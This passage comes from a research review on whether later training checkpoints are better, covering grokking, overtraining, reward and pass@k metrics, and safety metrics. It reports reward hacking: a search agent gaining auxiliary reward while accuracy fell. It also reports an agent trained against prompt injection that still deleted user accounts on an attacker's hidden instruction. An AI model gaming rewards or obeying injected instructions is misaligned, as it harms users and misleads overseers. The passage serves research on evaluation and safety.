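Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, avoid most of the hindsight problem by using measures that do not refer to the final algorithm. They split a network into an encoder φ, which turns an input x into a list of numbers, and a final layer W, which turns that list into an answer:

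f(x) = W φ(x)

To grade the encoder, they randomly project its activations into fewer and fewer dimensions and find the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear boundary still separates the classes at least half the time. A smaller number means a more robust separation. On modular addition and two other algorithmic tasks, the encoder improved gradually before test accuracy jumped, while the final layer was still overfitted to the training examples. Together with the results of Nanda and colleagues, this is decent evidence that something relevant improves during the plateau.

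Not everything that changes during the plateau matters. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) tracked two properties through grokking. One was neural collapse, in which the activations for each class shrink into a tight cluster, and the other was relative flatness, which describes how little the loss changes when the weights change. Both accompanied generalisation, but the experiments showed that networks can generalise without neural collapse, whereas flatness seems necessary under mild assumptions. Plotting the two against training time would not have shown this difference.

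Whether a plateau violates the test's first premise also depends on what the metric is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure accuracy on new sums, the premise fails, because accuracy was flat for thousands of epochs and a metric that rose steadily over that period was measuring something else. The premise holds if the metric is meant to measure how much of the general algorithm the network has built, since that was increasing and test accuracy was too insensitive to show it.

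Grokking, like double descent, depends heavily on the training settings. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. They attribute it to the size of the weights, because networks with large weights can fit the training data but test loss is low only within a narrower range of sizes. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that grokking occurs even in ridge regression, a simple linear method, and that suitable settings remove it. The image example in *Omnigrok* used a small sample of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Chou and colleagues found that its ill-posed training setup first damaged the encoder, so part of the apparent delay was the time the encoder took to recover.

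### Collapse after grokking

Most grokking experiments end soon after test accuracy has risen. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) continued well past that point, training a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST digits for 10 million steps, or 2 million passes through the data at 200 images per step. They used no weight decay and multiplied the network's starting weights by 8. Test accuracy began to rise quickly after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about 1 million, and had dropped to about 50% by the end, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They called this anti-grokking.

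Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, added a transformer for addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy averaged 97% around the peak and 68% in the late phase. They exaggerate when they describe both collapses as a return to chance, since guessing would give 10% on the digits and less than 1% on the sums.

Even with the same run and metric, the result of a checkpoint-order test on the digit network would depend almost entirely on the spacing of the checkpoints. With one checkpoint per million steps, the first of ten falls on the peak. If accuracy then declines steadily, ρ for test accuracy is −1. With six checkpoints at 100 steps, 1,000 steps and so on up to 10 million, only the last one comes after the peak. If accuracy rises across the first five and the last still beats the earliest four, ρ is 0.94.

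Prakash and Martin compared several diagnostics that need no test data. Two come from WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that Martin developed. For a layer with weight matrix W, which has N rows, the tool computes the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N and fits a power law to the largest ones:

density of eigenvalues ∝ λ^−α

According to the theory behind the tool, the exponent α is at least about 5 or 6 in a layer that is still close to random, about 2 in an ideal layer, and below 2 in an overfitted layer.

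The tool also counts "correlation traps". It shuffles all the entries of W, which should make the matrix look random, and counts the eigenvalues that still lie far outside the range random-matrix theory predicts. A few extremely large weights can produce such outliers. The exponents in the table are averages over layers. The digit network in the table has no weight decay, and its trap counts are for the first layer.

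| | Before grokking | Around the peak | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: test accuracy | Low | Highest | About 50% |
| Digits: α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Digits: traps | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Sums: test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Sums: α | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
| Sums: traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

On the digits, α fell throughout training, so a researcher who took a lower α to mean a better network would find a perfect trend and miss the collapse. According to the theory, α should instead be close to 2. But distance from 2 doesn't distinguish the peak from the collapse on the digits, because the average α was 2.9 at the peak and 1.1 at the collapse, both 0.9 away. Whether α is above or below 2 does distinguish them. On the sums, α rose again after the collapse, so distance from 2 is the better test there.

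In their 2025 paper, Prakash and Martin wrote that α alone distinguished all three phases. In their 2026 paper, which included the second task, they made the traps their main signal and α a secondary one. The traps appeared on both tasks when accuracy fell, but they were absent both before grokking and at the peak. They therefore don't track the improvement, and a checkpoint-order test would show a flat line followed by a late change.

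The other diagnostics mostly failed to detect the collapse. Activation sparsity, the share of hidden units that are inactive, dipped slightly near the peak but generally kept rising, so it would pass a checkpoint-order test on this run with a high ρ. An estimate of how sensitive the network is to deleting a tenth of its weights stayed low. The total size of the weights grew both while test accuracy rose and while it fell. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the total shrank as test accuracy rose, so whether it grows or shrinks reflects the weight decay setting more than the network's ability.

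The transformer measurements also bear on progress measures like those Nanda and colleagues built. Prakash and Martin compared three checkpoints with test accuracies of 13%, 100% and 60%. In the network's output, the power of the algorithm's strongest frequency rose from about 89,000 to 209,000 to 9,956,000. In the embedding, where the network first encodes the numbers, the same frequency's share of the total went from 6.7% to 21.8% to 2.1%. The output measure would therefore have passed the order test even though accuracy fell at the last checkpoint, while the embedding measure rose and fell with accuracy. The rise in the output may partly reflect larger outputs in general. Restricted loss might have worked better because it penalises wrong answers.

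Weight decay made a large difference on the digits. With a small amount (0.01), test accuracy fell slightly after the peak and then stayed nearly level. The tool still found two traps in the first layer and one in the second, so traps alone do not indicate a serious loss of accuracy. Prakash and Martin suggest that, without weight decay, the digit network eventually memorises particular training images. The main input pattern of its first layer changed from noise to a smooth ring at the peak, and later to something like a handwritten 8.

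Martin has a stake in these conclusions, since he built the tool, helped to develop the theories behind it and works at the consultancy Calculation Consulting. His comparison between diagnostics therefore calls for caution, especially where the reading of α changes from task to task. His stake matters less for the collapse, which is visible in ordinary test accuracy. The setup is a better reason for doubt, because the digit network closely resembles the *Omnigrok* example that Chou and colleagues diagnosed as an artefact of its training recipe. However, the transformer's decline suggests that the collapse is not peculiar to the digit network.

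### Does any of this happen in language-model pretraining?

Large language models read most of their pretraining text about once, so they have little chance to memorise it through repetition. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) make the clearest claim of grokking under these conditions in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. They studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters, and counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. Accuracy on benchmarks for mathematics, code, common sense and science began to climb steadily only after many texts had been memorised. The delay differed between groups of texts, so Li, Fan and Zhou call the grokking "local".

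This is weaker evidence than the name suggests. When training makes a single pass through the data, a model can meet the criterion on a text before reading it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalisation. Selection also partly explains their most striking curves. They grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to consistently answer them correctly, so each group's accuracy necessarily jumps at that checkpoint. The lag in the ungrouped results does not have this problem, but it shows only that benchmark accuracy can improve late, which is much less surprising than the original grokking.

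Li and colleagues also proposed two metrics of generalisation based on the routes that texts take through OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer sends its input to a few of many sub-networks. One metric measures how much the routes of different texts differ, and the other measures how smoothly one text's route runs from layer to layer. Both had absolute correlations with benchmark accuracy of at least 0.92, but the analysis used only checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. For mathematics, the rank correlations were 0.9487, exactly the value that four checkpoints with one tie in accuracy would give. If accuracy never fell over those four, the number of training steps would also have had a rank correlation of 0.9487 with accuracy. Over the whole run, the difference between routes started low, rose, then fell, so that metric would have done badly on an ordinary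 checkpoint-order test.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tested much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, on five grammatical phenomena. It separated test sentences whose key phrases had occurred in the training text from those whose phrases had not. Models could do well on the familiar phrases before they did well on the unfamiliar ones. Here too, the paper found delayed improvement rather than a decline, and the models may already have been trained on other phrases that follow the same grammatical rule.

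There is even less evidence of double descent in language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, but this mainly concerns model size and is weaker evidence about training time. As for late collapse, Prakash and Martin ran their tool on two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and found an unusual number of layers with α below 2. They suggest that this may hurt performance, but α is an exponent measured from the weights, and a low value does not show that either model got worse.

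So these three patterns probably rarely cause a metric to fall during ordinary language model pretraining. The small Pythia models did get worse at some questions late in their runs, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity rather than to any of these patterns. A long plateau is more likely than a true decline, and it will mostly hurt metrics of abilities that appear late.

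More training is more likely to make a model worse when developers train for many epochs on a small dataset, especially one with wrong labels, as they might when training a classifier on human judgements. Pretraining could also come to involve more repetition of the same data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that grokking is relevant to language models because high-quality human text is running out and longer training on the same data might still produce generalisation. It doesn't support this with an experiment at that scale. If developers repeat their data many more times, evidence from single-pass runs will be a poor guide to whether later checkpoints are better.

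## What if a model improves in one respect and declines in another?

Training can improve one of a model's abilities while weakening another. Neither the earlier nor the later checkpoint is then better overall, and a metric's trend depends on which ability it measures. The assumption that later checkpoints are better treats quality as a single scale, so it does not hold in this case.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) is a practitioner's account of experiments on one or a few GPUs. It reports that a trained model with 14 billion parameters scored 16.7 percentage points above its starting point when it always chose the most likely next token, but 23.6 points below it with "thinking mode" switched on. A checkpoint-order test would pass an accuracy score from the first setting and fail one from the second.

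### Effective rank during pretraining

Even during ordinary pretraining, while loss falls almost steadily, other properties of a model reverse direction. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed one of them, effective rank, through checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions a model's activations really occupy. To compute it, they took the last layer's activation vector at the final token of many texts and found the variance σᵢ along each principal direction of these vectors. With pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ as each direction's share of the variance,

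RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four directions have equal shares of the variance, RankMe is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2.

Li and colleagues found three phases:

- **Warm-up.** While the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) is still rising, RankMe collapses. The model writes repetitive text that ignores the context.
- **Expansion.** RankMe then grows two- to threefold. The model's predictions increasingly match how often short phrases occur in the training text.
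- **Contraction.** RankMe falls again as variance concentrates in the dominant directions. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, comes in this phase.

The larger OLMo-2 model may go through further expansions and contractions late in its run. A researcher who tested effective rank as a quality metric could therefore get a positive or negative ρ, depending on which checkpoints were available. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, rose through both the expansion and the contraction, so neither a rise nor a fall in effective rank means that the model is getting better.

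Li and colleagues tested how much the weaker directions matter in finished models. When they kept only the ten strongest directions in Pythia-1B, its accuracy on SciQ fell from 84% to 23%. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 85%, so the many weaker directions together held most of what the model needed. Li and colleagues take this as a reason to use measures such as RankMe, which cover every direction instead of only the strongest few.

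The phases also appeared in a very simple model, but the contraction occurred only when some tokens were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. This suggests that the phases follow from the training objective and the statistics of text, although their link to particular abilities in real models is only a correlation.

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether effective rank predicts performance. They trained 108 small OLMo-style models, with 4 to 75 million parameters, under different settings. Their main measure was the rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activations into a score for every token, so their results do not directly contradict those of Li and colleagues. Models with a higher rank usually had a lower loss, but there were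 many exceptions. Some 28-million-parameter models with nearly the same loss had ranks ranging from 40% to 80% of the maximum.

High rank was neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance, and training settings explained much of the variation in rank. Larger batches raised the rank even where they made the loss worse. Ending the learning rate decay at 10% of the peak, rather than near zero, also gave a higher rank and a worse loss. The rank of the activations, which is closer to what Li and colleagues measured, varied much less and did not reliably predict performance either.

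In one comparison by Kulkarni and colleagues, models trained on more text had both a higher rank and a lower loss. But they kept the number of training steps fixed, so the models with more text also had larger batches, which raise the rank on their own. Although the result resembles a passed checkpoint-order test, the larger batches may explain the higher rank.

### Do all small models get worse late in training?

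The same experiments are relevant to the small Pythia models, whose accuracy dropped late in training. Van der Wal and colleagues thought these models had too little capacity. In Pythia-14M, loss on pretraining text also rose towards the end, just as the rank of the unembedding matrix fell sharply. The model became worse at predicting text, so a metric that fell at the same time correctly reflected a decline.

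Kulkarni and colleagues then trained an OLMo model of the same size with a matching configuration. The only architectural difference from Pythia was that each layer applied its two main operations in sequence rather than in parallel. Neither its loss nor its rank got worse. Another version, trained on less text with smaller batches, gradually lost much of its rank, but its loss did not rise.

Neither small size nor low rank is therefore enough on its own to cause late degradation. Kulkarni and colleagues also call low rank unnecessary for the decline, but their comparison does not show this, because the one model that got worse also lost rank. They suspect that Pythia's parallel design is the cause but did not test it separately. A metric that falls late in training may therefore be correct on a small Pythia model, while the same fall on a small OLMo model needs another explanation.

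### Better base models that are harder to fine-tune

A checkpoint can also improve at everything researchers measure directly and still become a worse starting point for further training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better on every benchmark. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored lower than the one from 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and by about 2% on ARC, a test of school science. Its performance had dropped to roughly the level of a checkpoint with half as much training. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

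ARC would therefore pass a checkpoint-order test on the base models but fail the late part of such a test on their fine-tuned versions, even though its scores could be accurate in both cases.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. At first, the base model improved faster than its fragility grew, so models that trained longer still performed better after the noise was added. Later, the fragility outweighed the improvement. Fine-tuning had a similar effect because it also changes the pretrained weights.

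Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe this with a standard approximation. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by about

½ ‖Δ‖² κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change and κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. A model in a sharply curved region loses more from the same change than a model in a flat one. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during new training forgetting.

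Watts and colleagues again found that ordinary pretraining made models more fragile, this time in models with 20 to 150 million parameters. They then used an optimiser that favours weights whose loss stays low after small changes. In one comparison, where both models had learned new code equally well, the pretraining loss rose by 0.1 for the model trained with this optimiser and by 0.5 for the other. The first model's base loss was similar or slightly worse, so evaluating only the base models would not have revealed its advantage. Some members of the team had also worked on the original study, so this is not a fully independent confirmation.

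In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found a more specific cause, a falling learning rate. They examined SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Sharpness stayed flat until the learning rate fell, then surged, and so did the amount the model forgot in later fine-tuning. This is a sudden regression in how well the model's abilities survive further training, at a point where its developers would expect the base model to improve.

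Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and learning-rate decay is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues decayed the learning rate to zero in all their controlled runs, yet the longer runs were more fragile. However, the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates.

Springer and colleagues did not see overtraining in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, and in their small models a well-chosen learning rate for fine-tuning prevented it on some tasks. Rofin and colleagues found that lower learning rates during fine-tuning preserved more of the model's general ability at the same training loss. Longer pretraining therefore does not always make models worse, but a better base checkpoint may not be better after fine-tuning.

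### Perplexity as a predictor

Developers often judge base models by perplexity, a measure of prediction error that rises and falls with held-out loss. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested how well it predicts results after fine-tuning. They made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned them all, and compared every pair. The variant with lower perplexity did better after fine-tuning in only 33% of pairs for common-sense reasoning, 38% for answering questions from retrieved documents, and 35% for answering them from memory, all below the 50% expected by chance.

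This is probably partly because the variants had different training objectives. Some had learned to fill in missing stretches of text, which ordinary perplexity does not reward because it tests only next-token prediction. A version of perplexity based on filling gaps was right in 61 to 70% of pairs. Testing the intended task directly did not always work either. When the variants answered questions from memory with five examples in the prompt, their accuracy correctly predicted only 47% of the time which of two variants would do better on those questions after fine-tuning.

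Zeng and colleagues' results show that perplexity can accurately measure text prediction and still be a bad guide to a model's later usefulness. However, the study compared different models, not checkpoints of one run, so it does not show that falling perplexity usually predicts worse performance after fine-tuning.

### When reward rises and quality falls

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or another model gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward therefore usually rises, but the answers may not improve if the reward poorly represents what the developer wants. A model is reward hacking when it scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

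Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this with a known right answer in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and then trained language models to please the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they described the large model's score by the curve

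R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's outputs have moved from where they started, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. Beyond that point, later checkpoints have higher training rewards but lower true scores. A checkpoint-order test would give the small reward model a nearly perfect ρ and the large reward model a lower one, even though the large model was the ground truth in this experiment.

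Verma describes a similar failure in a search agent, a language model that looks up information before answering. Its reward combined points for correct answers with points for other things, such as supporting an answer with sources and keeping costs down. The reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the agent was collecting the extra points without being right. Verma also mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

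The remedy in the book is to pay the extra points only when the answer is correct:

R = R_goal + g(R_goal) · R_aux

R_goal is the reward for correctness, R_aux is the sum of the extra rewards, and g applies the extra rewards only when the answer is correct. Without g, the agent could become better at citing sources but less accurate during training, so a citation metric could rise while an accuracy metric fell, with both measuring the changes correctly.

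These runs come from one practitioner and most were not repeated across seeds, so they can't establish how common the problem is. But one clear case is enough to show that rising reward doesn't prove a model improved.

### One attempt or many

When a program can check answers, as in mathematics, researchers often ask how many problems a model solves within k attempts. They call this pass@k. If they generate N answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

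pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k answers drawn from the N are all wrong. The final score is the average over problems.

Pass@1 and pass@64 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.1. Its expected pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@64 is above 99%. After training, it solves five of the problems with probability 0.6 and never solves the other five. Pass@1 has risen to 30%, but pass@64 has fallen to 50%. The new model is better for a user who wants one answer but worse for a search that can check many.

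Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* and argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. *ProRL* (2025) disputed this, reporting that longer training on more varied tasks let a model solve problems that its base model failed no matter how many times it tried.

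Li and colleagues found a reversal in an 8-billion-parameter model on AMC-23, a set of competition problems. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model beat its starting point at pass@16 but did worse than both the starting point and intermediate checkpoints at pass@256. Verma reports a smaller reversal, in which first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points and best-of-64 success fell by about three.

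This evidence supports the narrower claim that reinforcement learning can reduce success over many attempts, but not that it always does. The effect depends on the tasks, the length of training and the starting model. Success at very large k is also hard to interpret when answers are short, because some of 256 attempts may be lucky guesses.

The AMC-23 result is unusually well controlled for metric validation because pass@16 and pass@256 use the same model, problems and answer checker, and their formulas differ only in k. A researcher who compared the first and last checkpoints would accept pass@16 as a metric and reject pass@256, although both correctly measure what they are supposed to.

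### How often is the last checkpoint the best?

The last checkpoint in a training run is not always the best one. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared taking the last checkpoint with four other selection rules. They trained three models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer on three mathematics datasets, saved ten checkpoints per run, and tested on four benchmarks. The last checkpoint was best or tied for best in seven of the 36 comparisons.

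If five rules for choosing a checkpoint were equally good and never tied, each would win only about seven of 36 comparisons, so a low win count doesn't by itself make the last checkpoint a bad choice. On average, the last checkpoint was no worse than two common alternatives. Its accuracy over all 36 comparisons was 18.7%, compared with 18.5% for the checkpoint with the best reward on held-out problems and 18.4% for the one with the best training reward.

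Nguyen and colleagues propose choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward on the problems the model was most uncertain about. This rule averaged 19.9%. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, because they tuned one of its settings on a benchmark also used in the comparison. They also did not score all ten checkpoints on the benchmarks, so their results don't show how often the last checkpoint was the best of its run.

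The best checkpoint also depends on the measure. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, trained classifiers on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, then chose checkpoints by several kinds of validation loss and by direct measures such as accuracy. No criterion was best in every case. When training ran to its planned end, choosing by the measure of interest often worked at least as well as choosing by loss. The ranking of the criteria changed when each was also used to decide when to stop training.

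Loss and accuracy can disagree because loss has no upper limit for a single example. Suppose 99 of 100 examples improve from a loss of 0.3 to 0.2, while the loss on one wrong answer grows from 2 to 20 because the model has become very confident in it. Average loss rises from 0.32 to 0.40, although almost every prediction got better and accuracy did not fall. A researcher who uses loss would conclude that the model got worse, while one who uses accuracy would not.

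### Reorderings that come from the schedule or the test

Some apparent gains and losses, such as those caused by learning-rate decay, have little to do with how much a model has learned. Kulkarni and colleagues found that a model whose learning rate ended near zero had a lower loss than a similar model whose learning rate stopped at 10% of its peak. In most public runs, the middle checkpoints have a higher learning rate than the last one. The last checkpoint therefore benefits from the decay as well as from the extra text, and a metric can rise at the end of a run because of the decay.

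Learning-rate decay can even reverse a ranking. Watts and colleagues trained models with 60 million parameters on the same amount of text and varied only the length of the final decay. Decaying over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but decaying over the last 5%, the shortest decay they tried, gave the best balance between learning new code and keeping old abilities. Springer and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their small-scale experiments by training a separate model for each training length and decaying the learning rate to zero every time.

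Small test sets are another source of false reorderings. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±16.3 percentage points with 36 questions, ±9.8 with 100, ±4.4 with 500 and ±3.1 with 1,000. Suppose that training raises true accuracy from 50% to 53%. If each checkpoint answers its own random set of 100 questions, the earlier one will score higher about one time in three. With 1,000 questions each, this happens about 9% of the time. Giving both checkpoints the same questions usually makes it less likely, because they tend to get the same ones wrong.

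Verma made this mistake with the search agent. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on a TriviaQA test of about 36 questions and seemed to be the peak of the run. On 500 questions it scored 55.6%, and the gaps that had guided the choice of checkpoint disappeared. Larger tests can still give inconsistent results. Two later evaluations of another checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Sampling alone is unlikely to explain that difference, so the procedure probably changed in some way that Verma has not identified.

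A training reward and a held-out test can also disagree briefly, even when both will eventually rise, because the reward can lag behind changes in the model's ability. In Verma's runs the lag was roughly 50 to 100 steps, but it will differ in other runs.

### What should rise at each stage

The first premise of a checkpoint-order test has to specify an ability and a stage of training, because "the model got better" is too vague. The evidence supports some combinations of ability and stage much better than others.

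| Stage | Fair to expect improvement | Not fair to expect improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Prediction of held-out text; broad benchmarks that the model can already do above chance | Effective rank; performance after later fine-tuning |
| Learning-rate decay at the end of pretraining | Prediction of held-out text | Resistance to forgetting |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Held-out examples of the task in the fine-tuning data | General knowledge and reasoning; prediction of pretraining text |
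| Reinforcement learning | The training reward; first-attempt success on similar tasks, if the reward checks correctness well | Success over many attempts; other tasks; human judgements that the reward only imitates |

The expectations for pretraining are the safest, because pretraining optimises text prediction and many abilities improve along with it, though the small Pythia models are an exception. For supervised fine-tuning, Rofin and colleagues found that general ability fell in all four of the models they tuned on conversations. A general benchmark score that declines during this kind of training may reflect real forgetting, so the decline should not count against the benchmark. In reinforcement learning, a rise in the training reward is the easiest prediction to make but the least useful for validation, because training optimises that reward directly.

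Researchers should choose which row of checkpoints to use and which ability to test before they look at the scores. Verma compared four ways of stabilising a training run and found that one had the highest validation accuracy at step 40, while another reached the highest training reward within 100 steps. Someone who chose the measure after seeing these results could have declared either method the best. The developer of a new metric has the same freedom when explaining why a score fell.

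## Can safety metrics be tested by assuming that training makes a model safer?

Safety metrics can be tested this way only for some kinds of training. Language models do not reliably become safer as they train, because most training has another purpose and can raise or lower safety as a side effect. Before running a checkpoint-order test on a safety metric, a researcher needs a reason, based on the kind of training, to expect safety to move in a particular direction.

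| Training | Expected effect on safety | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Unknown | A trend in either direction may only reflect growing ability |
| Safety training | Safer | The model may do well on the test without behaving better elsewhere |
| Deliberate fine-tuning on harmful examples | Less safe | The model may not get worse, or may get worse only in some contexts |

### Pretraining

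A model learns from its pretraining corpus how people cause harm and why others object to it. Nobody knows in advance which will influence its behaviour more.

Many safety metrics also depend on abilities that an early checkpoint lacks. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measures an unsafe rate, the share of responses that give substantive help with a harmful request. A checkpoint from the first few steps writes gibberish, so its unsafe rate would be close to zero. The finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model had a rate of 39.0% on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The rate probably rose during pretraining simply because the model learned to write useful text of every kind.

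Refusals are a poor measure at this stage because a base model has learned to continue text, not to hold a conversation. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) instead uses unfinished sentences, which both base models and chat models can complete. One is "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model fine-tuned on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while a copy fine-tuned on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

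Pretraining seems to matter for safety later. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reports that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. But this finding does not separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning, so it gives no basis for predicting whether a safety metric should rise or fall as training proceeds.

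### Safety training can overshoot

Safety training is at least meant to make a model safer. Latif and colleagues scored twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints, including two series that start from the same base model. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models write out their reasoning first. Both series go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, and then reinforcement learning. The table shows how often their final answers were unsafe on SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, another set of harmful requests.

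| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Think, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| DPO | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, which fits what Google DeepMind found in Gemini. The unsafe rate then rose, and on SORRY-Bench it fell again with reinforcement learning.

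These reversals are enough to change the result of a checkpoint-order test. Assuming the DPO models were still safer than the base model, the four Instruct checkpoints have safety ranks of 1, 4, 2 and 3 on SORRY-Bench, so ρ is 0.4. The Think checkpoints have ranks of 1, 3, 2 and 4, so ρ is 0.8. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the same metric fails on the Instruct series and passes on the Think series. With only four checkpoints, a random order would also reach 0.8 one time in six.

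Some of the later changes may be noise. The AILuminate rates come from 1,200 prompts with one response each, so a rate of 15% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The difference between 13.8% and 15.3% is within that range, but the Instruct model's rise from 4.8% to 9.8% is not. The test is also somewhat circular, because the evidence that these models became less safe comes from the kind of metric that the test is supposed to check. A language model labelled every answer as safe or unsafe, and it could have mislabelled answers from one stage more often than those from another.

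An experiment with simulated robots mostly avoids that problem, because the simulator checks the safety rules. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do household tasks without creating hazards, such as leaving a burner on after cooking. They counted how many tasks the robot completed and how many it completed safely. The last column shows the share of completed tasks that were completed safely.

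| Training step | Completed | Completed safely | Safe share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.6% | 3.1% | 5% |
| 30 | 59.4% | 28.1% | 47% |
| 90 | 63.3% | 10.0% | 16% |
| 150 | 31.0% | 3.4% | 11% |

Safe completion peaked at step 30 and had lost nearly all of its gain by step 150. This was partly because the robot completed fewer tasks, but the share of completed tasks that were done safely also fell. Over the seven checkpoints from step 30 to step 150, the correlation between safe completion and training order is about −0.91 (ρ). A researcher who assumed that training made the model safer over those checkpoints would wrongly reject safe completion as a metric, even though it is very close to ground truth.

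Lee and colleagues used one seed and 32 test tasks, so a single task changes the score by about three points. They chose step 30 as the best checkpoint using the same tasks, which probably inflates its score. Training did not collapse when it skipped the initial supervised fine-tuning, and safe completion stayed between 15.6% and 25.0% from step 50 to step 210. Too much safety training can therefore undo its own benefits, but whether it does depends on the training recipe.

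*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that safety training is "non-monotone", meaning that it can leave a model less safe than no safety training. Its main example is a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The model rejected more than 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark. But when it worked as an agent with a tool for deleting user accounts, it carried out the attacker's deletion in 78% of attacks, while the model without this training refused.

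Li and Zhao attribute this to the model having learned to react to suspicious wording, which the deletion request did not contain. They also object to refusal scores in principle, because whether an action is harmful often depends on how much authority the user has granted, which refusal scores don't measure. Suppose two agents carry out a harmless request, one with a tool that can change a single folder and the other with a tool that can change the whole account. They get the same refusal score, although the second took far more authority than it needed.

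They conclude that training cannot make an agent's actions safe and that only outside controls on its tools can. The evidence does not support a conclusion that strong. Lee and colleagues taught a robot to act more safely, at least for a while, and its best checkpoint also did better with unfamiliar objects. But this result may not carry over to agents that use tools, because a hot burner is visible in the scene, while the limits of a user's permission may not appear anywhere in what the model reads.

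### Harmless fine-tuning that erodes refusals

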